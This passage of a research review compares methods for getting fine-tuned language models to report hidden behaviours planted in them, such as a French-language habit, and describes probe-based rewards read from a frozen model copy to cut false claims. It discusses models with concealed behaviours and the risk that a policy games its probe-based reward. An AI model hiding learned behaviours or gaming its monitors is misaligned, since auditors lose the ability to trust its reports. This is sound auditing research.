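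All of these behaviours were planted on purpose, but developers often worry about unintended side effects. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compares each of 213 fine-tuned models from a public website with its base model on 1,523 safety-related prompts, then trains reporting modules to describe the measured changes in 13 safety categories. The modules generalised to new models and new categories. The best design receives the base layer's output and the fine-tuning's change as two separate inputs, which makes the change easier to detect. But while it is switched on, it replaces that change with its own transformed version, so the network that writes the report is quite different from the fine-tuned model that a customer would use.

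### A comparison of self-report methods

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński compared the introspection adapter with their own method, SAR, which trains a new reporting LoRA for each model. SAR first runs the model on its fine-tuning data and on neutral text, and takes the average difference in activations as the direction of the learned behaviour. Training then keeps the model's activations close to this direction while it answers general questions about itself. Another loss term keeps the model describing the behaviour in ordinary English, because without it the model may start speaking French instead.

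Both methods were tested on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. Each model answered 100 general questions five times, and a question counted as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the behaviour.

| Measure, averaged over eight models | Introspection adapter | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct report | 39% | 66% |
| Answers that claimed a wrong behaviour | 59% | 29% |

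The introspection adapter's accuracy varied widely around these averages. It reported the behaviour correctly on every question for a model that inserts French phrases into English answers, but on none for a model that switches to French completely. At least 99% of its answers about the second model confidently described some other behaviour. Its accuracy also depended on how the behaviour had been trained. When the researchers used a different LoRA setup to teach a model to insert French phrases, the share of correct reports fell from 100% to 10%.

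The comparison favours SAR in some ways. Unlike the introspection adapter, SAR needs the model's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. The results also use SAR's best training checkpoint for each behaviour. When human raters checked the automated judge, the introspection adapter still made more false claims than SAR, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times as many. Neither method is good at identifying what triggers a behaviour. Even correct reports often came with an invented trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish.

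Split Personality Training's published figure isn't comparable with those of the other two methods. Its 96% is for judging individual answers as pass or fail, while the others have to name an unknown behaviour of the whole model, which is much harder.

### A frozen reader for a model in training

Developers sometimes judge a model during training with a module that reads its activations. Training the model against that module can shift the activations, so that the module no longer measures what it was meant to measure. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by running the module on a frozen copy of the original model.

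One project aimed to make the 12-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 invent fewer facts. The researchers first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check Gemma's claims with a web search, then trained probes on the frozen model's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. In the main training, one set of probes flags claims that are probably false, and the model being trained, the *policy*, keeps, withdraws or corrects each one. The policy's response is then run through the frozen original, where other probes use the activations to compute the reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights but not the original's.

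The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. That fall has three parts:

- 10 points came from the policy itself, which made fewer false claims even without any help.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the text as the policy wrote it. Seeing them seems to have made it more careful in what followed.
- 13 points came from the corrections themselves, which fixed or withdrew false claims.

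The new weights alone account for only about a sixth of the improvement. The original model, with the same probes and its own corrections inserted, already achieved a fall of around 31%. The 58% figure also required the system to generate 32 versions of each correction and use the probes to select the best.

The policy doesn't seem to have reduced its errors just by saying less. Its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims without inserted corrections and 59.1 with them, compared with 63.6 for the original model. Scores on standard tests barely changed. Using the probes to compute rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had judged every response.

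Because the probes read the frozen original model, the policy can't get a better rating by changing the activations for a given text. Those activations stay the same however much the policy's weights change. But the policy still generates the text, and it could learn to write corrections that the probes wrongly rate as good. The frozen image generator had the same weakness.

Prasad and colleagues found no sign that 360 steps of training had moved the policy's activations in a way that misled the probes. The probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the original model's activations or the policy's. However, Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and did the final check, so a mistake it made in both could go unnoticed. The researchers did check many of the labels by hand. Their main comparison included no version trained with probes on the policy's own activations, so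 the benefit of using a frozen copy remains unmeasured.

### Whether a fluent report is evidence

A reporting module doesn't have to learn to write, because the frozen base model already can. So its reports are fluent even when they are false, as the "mound of earth" example shows. Judging a report requires asking whether it would have been different if the model had represented something else.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this by applying SAR at five stages while a model was learning its French habit. SAR gave correct reports on at most 8% of questions while the habit was still weak, and on over 50% once the model had mostly learned it. The fine-tuning data was the same at every stage, so a method that only repeated the data should have reported the habit from the beginning. The increase is therefore good evidence that the reports depended on what the model had learned.

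Dietz and colleagues tested how much their reviewer relied on surface clues by swapping the instructions attached to the answers, so that an answer written under neutral instructions appeared with biased ones and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points when a Gemma model reviewed its own answers, and by 4.5 points when Gemma was trained on and reviewed answers by Qwen, whose reasoning it couldn't have remembered. They take the 4.7-point difference as a rough estimate of the effect of self-knowledge. This assumes that surface clues work equally well for both models' answers, which may not be true.

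A report can also draw on knowledge in the weights without showing what happened during a particular answer. The flawed Llama model had learned about the invented biases during training, so with the reviewer switched on, it could recognise one of them by rereading an answer, as it might in text written by someone else. Such a report can help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but it is weaker evidence of why the model wrote that answer.

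The hit-rate test used by Pepper and colleagues is more direct because it checks a description against the feature's behaviour on new text. A description that passes is informative even if the model produced it in an unusual way. For a statement such as "I tend to give harmful advice", the only equally simple check is to test whether the model gives harmful advice.

A negative report is even weaker evidence. With 256 versions of a correction to choose from, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than the ones Gemma chose by rating its own corrections in words. Gemma's activations evidently held information about which corrections were good that its verbal ratings didn't reflect.
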